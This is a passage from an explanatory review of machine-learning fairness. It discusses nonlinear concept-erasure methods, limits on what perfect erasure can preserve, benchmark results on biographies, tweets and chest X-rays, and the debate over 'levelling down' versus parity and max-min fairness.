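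In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) edit embeddings in several rounds. In each round, they train a neural network to reduce the embedding's dependence on the group, using a measure that detects both linear and nonlinear relationships. They also train the network to preserve information about the original embedding and, in one version, about the target label.

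Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to compute the representation Z and a decoder to reconstruct the original embedding from Z and the group. Z doesn't need to contain the group because the decoder receives it separately, and they penalize dependence between Z and the group to remove that information from Z. They don't use the target label.

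*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to linear erasure. It computes many nonlinear features from an embedding and removes the directions along which the groups' average features differ. Akbari and colleagues warn that linear erasure on nonlinear features stops only predictors that are linear in those features. Mogharabin and colleagues do prove a guarantee that covers every predictor, but it assumes a simple model of how the group affects the features.

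Testing whether erasure worked is also difficult. Akbari and colleagues describe an edited embedding from which neural networks could predict gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was about 80% accurate. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The edited embedding still contained gender information, but in a form that made the networks hard to train.

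### How much can survive perfect erasure

Many erasure methods don't aim at a particular target, because the embeddings may serve many purposes. They try to keep as much information as possible about the original embedding X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the limit. If Z contains no information about the group A, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

The proof assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs in more than one group, so X determines A. The argument is the same as for Zamani and colleagues' limit on how much Z can reveal about the label, with X in place of Y. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least H(A) bits of information about X. Z can keep more than H(X|A) bits only if it leaks at least one bit about the group for each extra bit.

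The employer's original embedding contains 1.97 bits. Sex accounts for 1 bit, so perfect erasure can keep at most 0.97.

One way to reach this limit is to set Z to 1 for qualified men and unqualified women, and to 0 for everyone else. Z is then 1 for 60 people of each sex, so it is independent of sex. Anyone who also knows a person's sex can reconstruct the original embedding, so Z keeps the full 0.97 bits. But half of the people with each value of Z are qualified, so Z alone contains no information about qualification.

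The earlier three-valued representation ("yes", "depends" and "no") also keeps 0.97 bits about X, and it keeps 0.8 bits about qualification. Two perfect erasures can thus retain the same amount of information about X but differ greatly in how useful they are for a given target.

Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, do take the target into account. They divide the directions in an embedding into those that help predict only the target, only the group, or both. They keep the first kind, discard the second, and add back as many of the shared directions as the user wants, for example just enough to keep 95% of the original accuracy. They prove that restoring each shared direction reduces the best attainable squared error or leaves it unchanged. Restoring all of them eliminates the loss.

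Shi and colleagues conclude that fairness can be achieved without losing accuracy if the directions for the target are all at right angles to those for the group. This requires a further condition, because the numbers along directions at right angles can still be statistically dependent. In the employer's embedding, the first number alone determines qualification and the second alone determines sex, so the two directions are at right angles. Discarding the second number loses no accuracy, but the first is still 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women.

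### Gender in biographies

The most common dataset for testing gender erasure is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies from the web. The target Y is the person's profession, one of 28, and A is their gender. About 54% of the people are men.

Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a classifier to predict people's professions from the embeddings of BERT, a language model from 2018. The differences between the shares of men and women it assigned to each profession added up to 0.57. One could therefore guess gender from the predicted profession alone correctly about 64% of the time, averaged over men and women. The classifier also identified women's professions more reliably than men's in professions with many women, and the correlation between this advantage and the share of women was 0.84.

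They then erased gender from the BERT embeddings with LEOPARD and with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM:

| | Gender guessed correctly | Profession predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Always guessing the largest class | 53.5% | 33.5% |

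Both LEOPARD rows are the cascaded version. In the last one, the predicted professions still had a total gap of 0.29 between men and women, even though the erasure looks almost perfect. A rule that used only the predicted profession could therefore guess gender correctly about 57% of the time, averaged over the two groups, where chance is 50%. So the gender classifier probably missed some of the remaining gender information.

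The same check raises doubts about Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues report that it reduced gender prediction to chance, but in their fairness results on BERT embeddings, the average gap per profession only fell from 0.0204 to 0.0147 after erasure. Over 28 professions, the remaining gap adds up to 0.41, which is enough to guess gender correctly about 60% of the time. Either they measured these gaps on embeddings from which gender had not been fully erased, or their gender classifiers missed some of the remaining information.

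Simai and colleagues compared their method with both versions of Obliviator on embeddings from four language models. For each model, the table gives profession accuracy at about the same level of gender leakage:

| Embeddings | Gender guessed correctly | Simai and colleagues' method | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
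| LLaMA (1 billion parameters) | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

They report the best of five runs for each method, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. They also used a stronger gender classifier than Saillenfest and Lemberger did, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.

Saillenfest and Lemberger cite Zhao and Gordon's theorem for the trade-off they observed, but the theorem doesn't explain its size. When its proof is extended to 28 classes, the theorem limits a classifier that satisfies parity to about 87% accuracy, assuming men's and women's actual professions differ as much as the predicted ones. A classifier using the unedited embeddings reached only 80%, so the bound doesn't require any loss. Parity might still reduce accuracy because biographies are noisy evidence of profession. But if 74% is attainable with little gender information left, most of the 24 to 29 points that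 FaRM and KRaM lost came from the methods themselves.

### Race in tweets

The usual test for race is DIAL, a collection of tweets in which A is the dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English. Dialect is only a proxy for the author's race. In DIAL-Sentiment, the target is whether the tweet is happy or sad. In DIAL-Mention, the target is whether it mentions another user.

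Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version of DIAL-Sentiment with equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and of each sentiment. The parity gap below is the difference between the dialects in the share of tweets classified as happy.

| | Race guessed correctly | Sentiment predicted correctly | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.0% | 75.8% | 0.13 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.03 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.02 |
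| LEOPARD, 15 directions | 57.2% | 70.2% | 0.03 |

FaRM and KRaM lowered accuracy by only two points here, far less than on the biographies. One likely reason is that label and group were less strongly linked. Another is that the model that produced these embeddings had already been trained to predict sentiment, which may have made sentiment easier to preserve. LEOPARD did worse because it can only discard whole directions. Dialect affected the embeddings nonlinearly, so LEOPARD had to discard most of the directions to hide it.

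Akbari and colleagues varied the link directly. They changed the mix of tweets so that African-American English made up 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the happy tweets and the remaining share of the sad ones. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the base-rate gap Δ is 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They then applied Obliviator without sentiment labels and recorded sentiment accuracy at fixed levels of race leakage:

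| Race guessed correctly | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.4 | Δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Reducing race prediction to 55% lowered accuracy by less than one point when there was no link, and by almost 15 points with the strongest link. At a gap of 0.4, accuracy fell about five points when erasure reduced race prediction to 65%, and another six when it was reduced from 65% to 55%.

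Akbari and colleagues attribute the pattern to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of how strongly the embeddings depend on race. A simpler explanation is that sentiment predicts dialect in the skewed data. With the strongest skew, anyone who knew a tweet's sentiment could guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time, so hiding dialect also means hiding sentiment.

The test tweets were probably less skewed than the training tweets, since accuracy without erasure fell as the skew increased. If both sets had been equally skewed, dialect would have been a useful clue to sentiment, and accuracy should have risen. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore come from erasing a link between dialect and sentiment that was mostly absent from the test data.

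### Embeddings from more capable models

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from embeddings of the biographies removed less information about profession when the embeddings came from a more capable model. Results for GPT-2 were similar to those for BERT, but LLaMA and DeepSeek embeddings kept more information about profession at the same level of gender leakage. When profession labels were available during erasure, accuracy in predicting profession from the DeepSeek embeddings fell only mildly as gender prediction dropped to chance.

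They suggest that more capable models separate profession from gender more cleanly. The biographies and professions were the same for every model, so differences between models can't come from the link between profession and gender in the data. The extra loss with BERT must come from its embeddings or from how well the erasure method handles them.

The advantage was smaller with the newer method of Simai and colleagues. At similar gender leakage, it kept 76% profession accuracy on DeepSeek embeddings and 74% on BERT embeddings. It kept 81% on LLaMA embeddings, but with more leakage. The DeepSeek and LLaMA embeddings have more dimensions (4,096 and 2,048) than BERT's (768), so the models' ability may not be the only cause of the advantage. None of the four models is newer than 2024.

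### Leakage once the label is known

Erasure can make it easier for someone who knows the label to identify the group. Suppose the employer's embedding contains only the first number, which is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for unqualified ones. Qualified men and women then have identical embeddings, and the only information about sex comes from the label.

The averages are 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. To remove the difference, the employer subtracts each group's average from its members' numbers:

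| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 1 | 0.4 |
| Qualified women | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unqualified men | 0 | −0.6 |
| Unqualified women | 0 | −0.4 |

Both groups now average zero. But among qualified applicants, a value of 0.4 now identifies a man and 0.6 a woman, so the edit has added a perfect marker of sex.

He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. Suppose a larger share of men than women is qualified. If a score is higher on average for qualified people and has the same average for men and women with the same label, its overall average must be higher for men. A linear edit that makes the overall averages equal must therefore either leave average differences between men and women with the same label or remove all linear information about the label. The same conflict arises with perfect nonlinear erasure, because when the label is linked to the group, a representation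 Z that helps predict the label can't be independent of the group both overall and among people with the same label.

They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The target was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has been treated. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so Δ was 0.77.

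They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which makes the groups' averages equal only among patients with the same diagnosis. In the employer's two-number embedding, TC-LEACE would remove the second number and leave the first unchanged. The table gives the AUROC for each prediction made from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
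|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the embeddings still contain information about chest tubes beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they predict a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.771, where chance is 0.5. A hospital could miss this if it compared only the overall AUROCs, which are 0.804 for the embedding alone and 0.886 for the diagnosis alone.

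LEACE did reduce this leakage, from 0.870. Subtracting group averages, as in the employer's example, increased it. For a neural network that was also given the diagnosis, subtracting the averages raised the AUROC by between 0.066 and 0.142 over the unedited embeddings, depending on which of three models produced them.

TC-LEACE left about as much leakage as LEACE but avoided most of the loss of accuracy for linear classifiers. It had little advantage when the link between group and label was weak. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, the gain was concentrated in the third with the strongest links, and the average gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE also preserves the overall difference between the groups that comes from the label, so it doesn't suit an organization that wants demographic parity.

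### Whether it helps to know the target

The 2026 papers appear to disagree about whether an erasure method should use the target label. Akbari and colleagues found that it helps. In Simai and colleagues' comparison on BERT embeddings of the biographies, Obliviator kept 61% profession accuracy with the labels and 56% without them. Akbari and colleagues saw a larger benefit on DIAL-Mention, where the target is yes-or-no. They suggest that such a target accounts for little of the information in an embedding, and 28 professions for more, so a method that tries to preserve everything gives the yes-or-no target low priority.

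Without the labels, Simai and colleagues' method kept more profession information on the biographies than the version of Obliviator that used them. It matched that version on DIAL-Mention and beat it on DIAL-Sentiment when little race information remained.

But this compares two different methods. The labels helped within Obliviator. Simai and colleagues found a better way to preserve information in general, but they didn't test whether adding the labels would improve their method too.

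In theory, the labels can matter a great deal when the target is linked to the group. The two perfect erasures of the employer's embedding kept the same total information, but one kept 0.8 bits about qualification and the other kept none. A method that only maximizes total information could produce either one.

Simai and colleagues prove that their ideal solution preserves everything except the group if the rest of the information is independent of the group. In simulations that broke this assumption, the method still hid the group and preserved the information unrelated to it almost perfectly, but it lost more of the information linked to the group as the link grew stronger. If the target depends on that linked information, the labels could help determine which part of it to keep.

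## Which group bears the errors

Overall accuracy does not show which group's predictions got worse. Zhao and Gordon's theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates under demographic parity, but the errors can fall on either group or both.

In the census records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, and men make up 67.3% of the people. Suppose a model knows everyone's income but must predict "high" at the same rate for both sexes. It then has a choice:

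| Shared rate of "high" predictions | Error among men | Error among women | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 21.15% | 9.85% | 9.85% | 9.85% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

The joint error is 19.7% in every row. The overall error is smallest in the last row, where every error falls on women, because women are the smaller group. There it equals Δ times their share, or 0.197 × 0.327. If men had been the minority, the overall error would have been smallest in the first row. Training a model only to minimise overall error under parity therefore favours placing the errors on the minority, whichever group that is.

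The kind of error differs too. In the first row, the model wrongly gives high-earning men a "low" prediction. In the last row, it gives a "high" prediction to 22% of low-earning women. If a lender offers credit to people with "high" predictions, these women receive offers they would not otherwise have had. The offers may help them or leave them with debts they can't repay. An error rate counts both outcomes the same as refusing credit to a high-earning man.

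### When removal brings the error rates together

Alongside their lower bound, Zhao and Gordon proved a more hopeful theorem about accuracy parity, which requires the two groups to have the same error rate. For any classifier built on a representation Z,

difference between the groups' error rates ≤ noise + distance + disagreement

The noise is the sum of the two groups' error rates when each group has its own best rule for predicting Y from Z. The distance is the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is zero if Z is independent of A. The disagreement is the share of people for whom the two groups' best rules give different answers, measured in the group where that share is smaller.

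The proof compares the classifier with each group's best rule. In each group, the classifier's error rate differs from the rate at which it contradicts that rule by at most the noise in that group. Judging the men by the women's rule instead of their own changes the men's rate of contradictions by at most the disagreement. The two rates are then the shares of men and of women whose Z-values fall in the same set, where the classifier contradicts the women's rule. For any set, these shares differ by at most the distance.

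Suppose that 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified, and that one rule identifies them all from Z, so the noise and the disagreement are both zero. If the best guess of sex from Z is wrong 45% of the time, the distance is 0.10, and any classifier built on Z, even a bad one, has error rates for men and women that differ by at most 10 percentage points. Removing the remaining information about sex from Z would make the two rates equal.

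The theorem's guarantee is much weaker when base rates differ, because its three terms always add up to at least Δ. The rate at which each group's best rule makes positive predictions differs from that group's base rate by at most the group's noise, and the two rules' rates differ by at most the distance plus the disagreement. Removing group information shrinks the distance, so the noise and the disagreement must cover the rest of Δ. In the three-valued representation of the census records, for example, the distance and the noise are zero, but the best rules for men and women disagree about everyone with the value "depends", who make up 19.7% of people.

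On the census records, the theorem therefore can't guarantee a difference below 0.197, and Zhao and Gordon's network had a difference of only 0.115 before they removed anything. At the strongest setting of the adversary it was 0.112. The error rate for each sex follows from the joint error and the difference:

| Weight ρ | Error among men | Error among women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.115 |
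| 5 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 0.106 |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 0.112 |

Zhao and Gordon say the difference persists because the data are noisy and the best prediction rule for men is not the best one for women. Men's incomes are also harder to predict because they are more evenly split between high and low.

The strongest setting made predictions about four percentage points worse for each sex. It also narrowed the parity gap, but the gap alone doesn't show whether women received more positive predictions or men received fewer.

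### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for equality achieved by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld a decision by the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The closure made access equal by leaving both Black and white residents without public pools.

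In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the usual fairness methods level down by default. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can reduce this harm by reclassifying the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk". Once further changes would cause too many false alarms, the hospital can still close any remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This misses more cancers among white patients without detecting any more among Black patients.

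A method that maximizes accuracy under a parity requirement will often lower one group's rate of positive decisions while raising the other's. Parity requires the groups to have the same rate but doesn't specify what it should be. Reversing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions.

The employer whose applicants had a 90%, 60%, 40% or 10% chance of being qualified can illustrate the alternatives:

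| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Errors on men | Errors on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 70 | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Parity with the fewest errors | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Women raised to 50, men unchanged | 70 | 50 | 16 | 20 |
| Women raised to 70, men unchanged | 70 | 70 | 16 | 36 |

The policy in the last row satisfies parity without taking a place from any man, but it makes 52 errors instead of 40. The employer has to accept 20 women who each have only a 10% chance of being qualified. The policy in the third row makes fewer errors than ordinary parity and helps women just as much, but it leaves a gap of 0.20.

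Mittelstadt and colleagues call the last two rows levelling up. They propose replacing parity with a minimum rate that every group must reach, so lowering a group's rate does not help meet the requirement. They tested this on the census records by giving each sex its own cut-off. As they raised the minimum, the women's rate of positive predictions rose until it equalled the men's, and then both rose together. When they enforced ordinary parity instead, the men's rate fell. Levelling up all the way to parity reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did, as it does for the employer.

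The employer's last row also needs a shortlist of 140 people, whereas the first two need 100. If there are only 100 places, each extra place for a woman means one fewer for a man. Mittelstadt and colleagues don't count this as levelling down, because the loss is necessary for someone else's gain. Their objection applies best to goods that one person can have without depriving another, such as a correct diagnosis. They point out that a classifier normally has no information about how many places there are, so it can't distinguish the two situations.

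### Evidence from images and tables

In image recognition, fairness methods have often made predictions worse for every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a range of existing methods, including an adversarial one, on CelebA face photographs, with sex as the group. All of them lowered accuracy for both groups, including the group that started with lower accuracy. All but one also lowered the share of positive cases that the model found.

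Requiring equal error rates during training may fail to equalize them on new images because large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. Both groups then have almost no training errors, so the requirement is already met and there is nothing to rebalance. The differences appear only on new images. A method can still narrow them by making the model worse, since a model that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds perfectly. This explanation doesn't cover demographic parity, which a perfect model can violate.

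Their own remedy was to generate more varied training images by blending similar faces that share a label. Averaged over 32 labels, with 10,000 original training images, this raised accuracy for the worse-off group from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases the model found also grew, from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points, which made the model less fair by the usual measure.

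The largest comparison on medical images is *MEDFAIR* by Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022). They trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, using ordinary training and ten alternatives, including the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues and the class-conditional method of Zhao, Coston and colleagues. No alternative did significantly better than ordinary training on the overall AUROC, the gap between groups or the AUROC of the worst-off group, whether the test data came from the same sources as the training data or from different ones.

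A method can fail to help without levelling down, so that result alone doesn't show that the methods harmed anyone. The 660 training runs by Jones and colleagues give more direct evidence. In those runs, adversarial removal left both groups' accuracy on unaltered images about the same or lowered it.

Researchers usually train a model with several settings and keep the version with the best overall performance. Zong and colleagues found a simpler way to help the worst-off group, which was to keep the version that performed best for that group. This significantly improved the group's AUROC without significantly lowering the overall AUROC.

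Poorly tuned baselines may have made some fairness methods look better than they are. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets and kept the model that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group. They checked whether each fairness method helped both groups, helped one at the other's expense, or harmed both. Many methods did not reliably beat the tuned model. Varying the training images, for example by rotating or recoloring them, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

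On tabular data, fairness methods usually benefit at least one group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, one of them adversarial, on 44 tasks such as predicting income, credit and reoffending. Depending on the method, the rate of favorable predictions rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 31.3% to 62.5%. They describe this as a zero-sum trade-off, unlike in image recognition, where every group loses.

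The contrast may come partly from what the researchers measured. When the employer adopts parity in the way that makes the fewest errors, 20 places move from men to women, which is zero-sum, but errors also rise from 16 to 20 in both groups, so both groups lose accuracy. The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference, because most of the methods Zietlow and colleagues tested also found fewer positive cases in both groups.

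Chen and colleagues also applied the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group and left the advantaged group's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group still benefited, overall accuracy was similar to when the method was applied to everyone, and the overall rate of favorable predictions rose by only about 0.01. This is levelling up with a much smaller downside than in the employer's example, although they present the test as preliminary.

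Levelling down can also happen in commercial systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to make the audience for advertisements of opportunities, such as jobs, more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced the imbalance measured under the settlement but made the advertisements more expensive, so fewer people saw them. The settlement did not require the total audience to stay the same size.

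### The worst-off group or parity

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error rate in the group where that rate is highest. Under this criterion, known as max-min or minimax fairness, the best classifier is the one that minimises

the larger of (error in group 0, error in group 1)

Making the better-off group worse off, known as levelling down, can't improve this score. Zong and colleagues consider it the better criterion for diagnosis because it fits a doctor's duties to do good and avoid harm. Jones and colleagues likewise say that levelling down is probably unacceptable in diagnosis.

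The criterion gives little reason to remove group information. A model that can use each patient's sex can apply the best rule for each sex, which minimises the error rates for both men and women. Hiding sex can't improve on that unless the training data are misleading or the model has learned its task poorly.

It also depends on what counts as being badly off. In the census experiment, men have the higher error rate, but they also earn more and receive more positive predictions. Minimising the larger error rate would mean improving predictions for men first.

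Defenders of parity point to decisions where nobody trusts the labels. Mittelstadt and colleagues, despite their criticisms, consider demographic parity suitable for hiring, lending and education when past decisions are likely to have been prejudiced and there is no agreed truth to predict. The harm to a rejected applicant is then the rejection itself. Accuracy is a poor guide in these cases because a model that copies the biased recruiter's labels achieves a perfect max-min score while rejecting half of the qualified women.

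Scarcity is another reason to give priority to equality between groups. Zong and colleagues suggest doing so when patients compete for something like intensive-care beds, since one patient's gain is then another's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss American college sports, where a similar argument applies. Colleges have long funded prestigious men's teams far more generously than women's teams, and most could not afford to fund every team at that level. Equality therefore requires taking some funding from the men's teams, which its defenders justify by arguing that the men were never entitled to the advantage.

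Levelling down can be a useful protest. During a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone. Gay and lesbian couples still couldn't get licences, but this put all couples in the same position and added pressure to extend marriage to them. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly keep a model less accurate than it could be for an advantaged group until the model's owner improved its accuracy for the others. They accept such reasons for levelling down in principle, but object that researchers who enforce parity rarely give any.

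*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes requiring equal expected benefits across groups while guaranteeing each group a baseline, which is what it would receive without any fairness requirement. For the employer, if the benefit is a place on the shortlist, the baselines are 70 places for men and 30 for women. Meeting both conditions would take at least 70 places for each sex, so an employer with only 100 places can't do it and has to decide whether 70 was a fair baseline for men.
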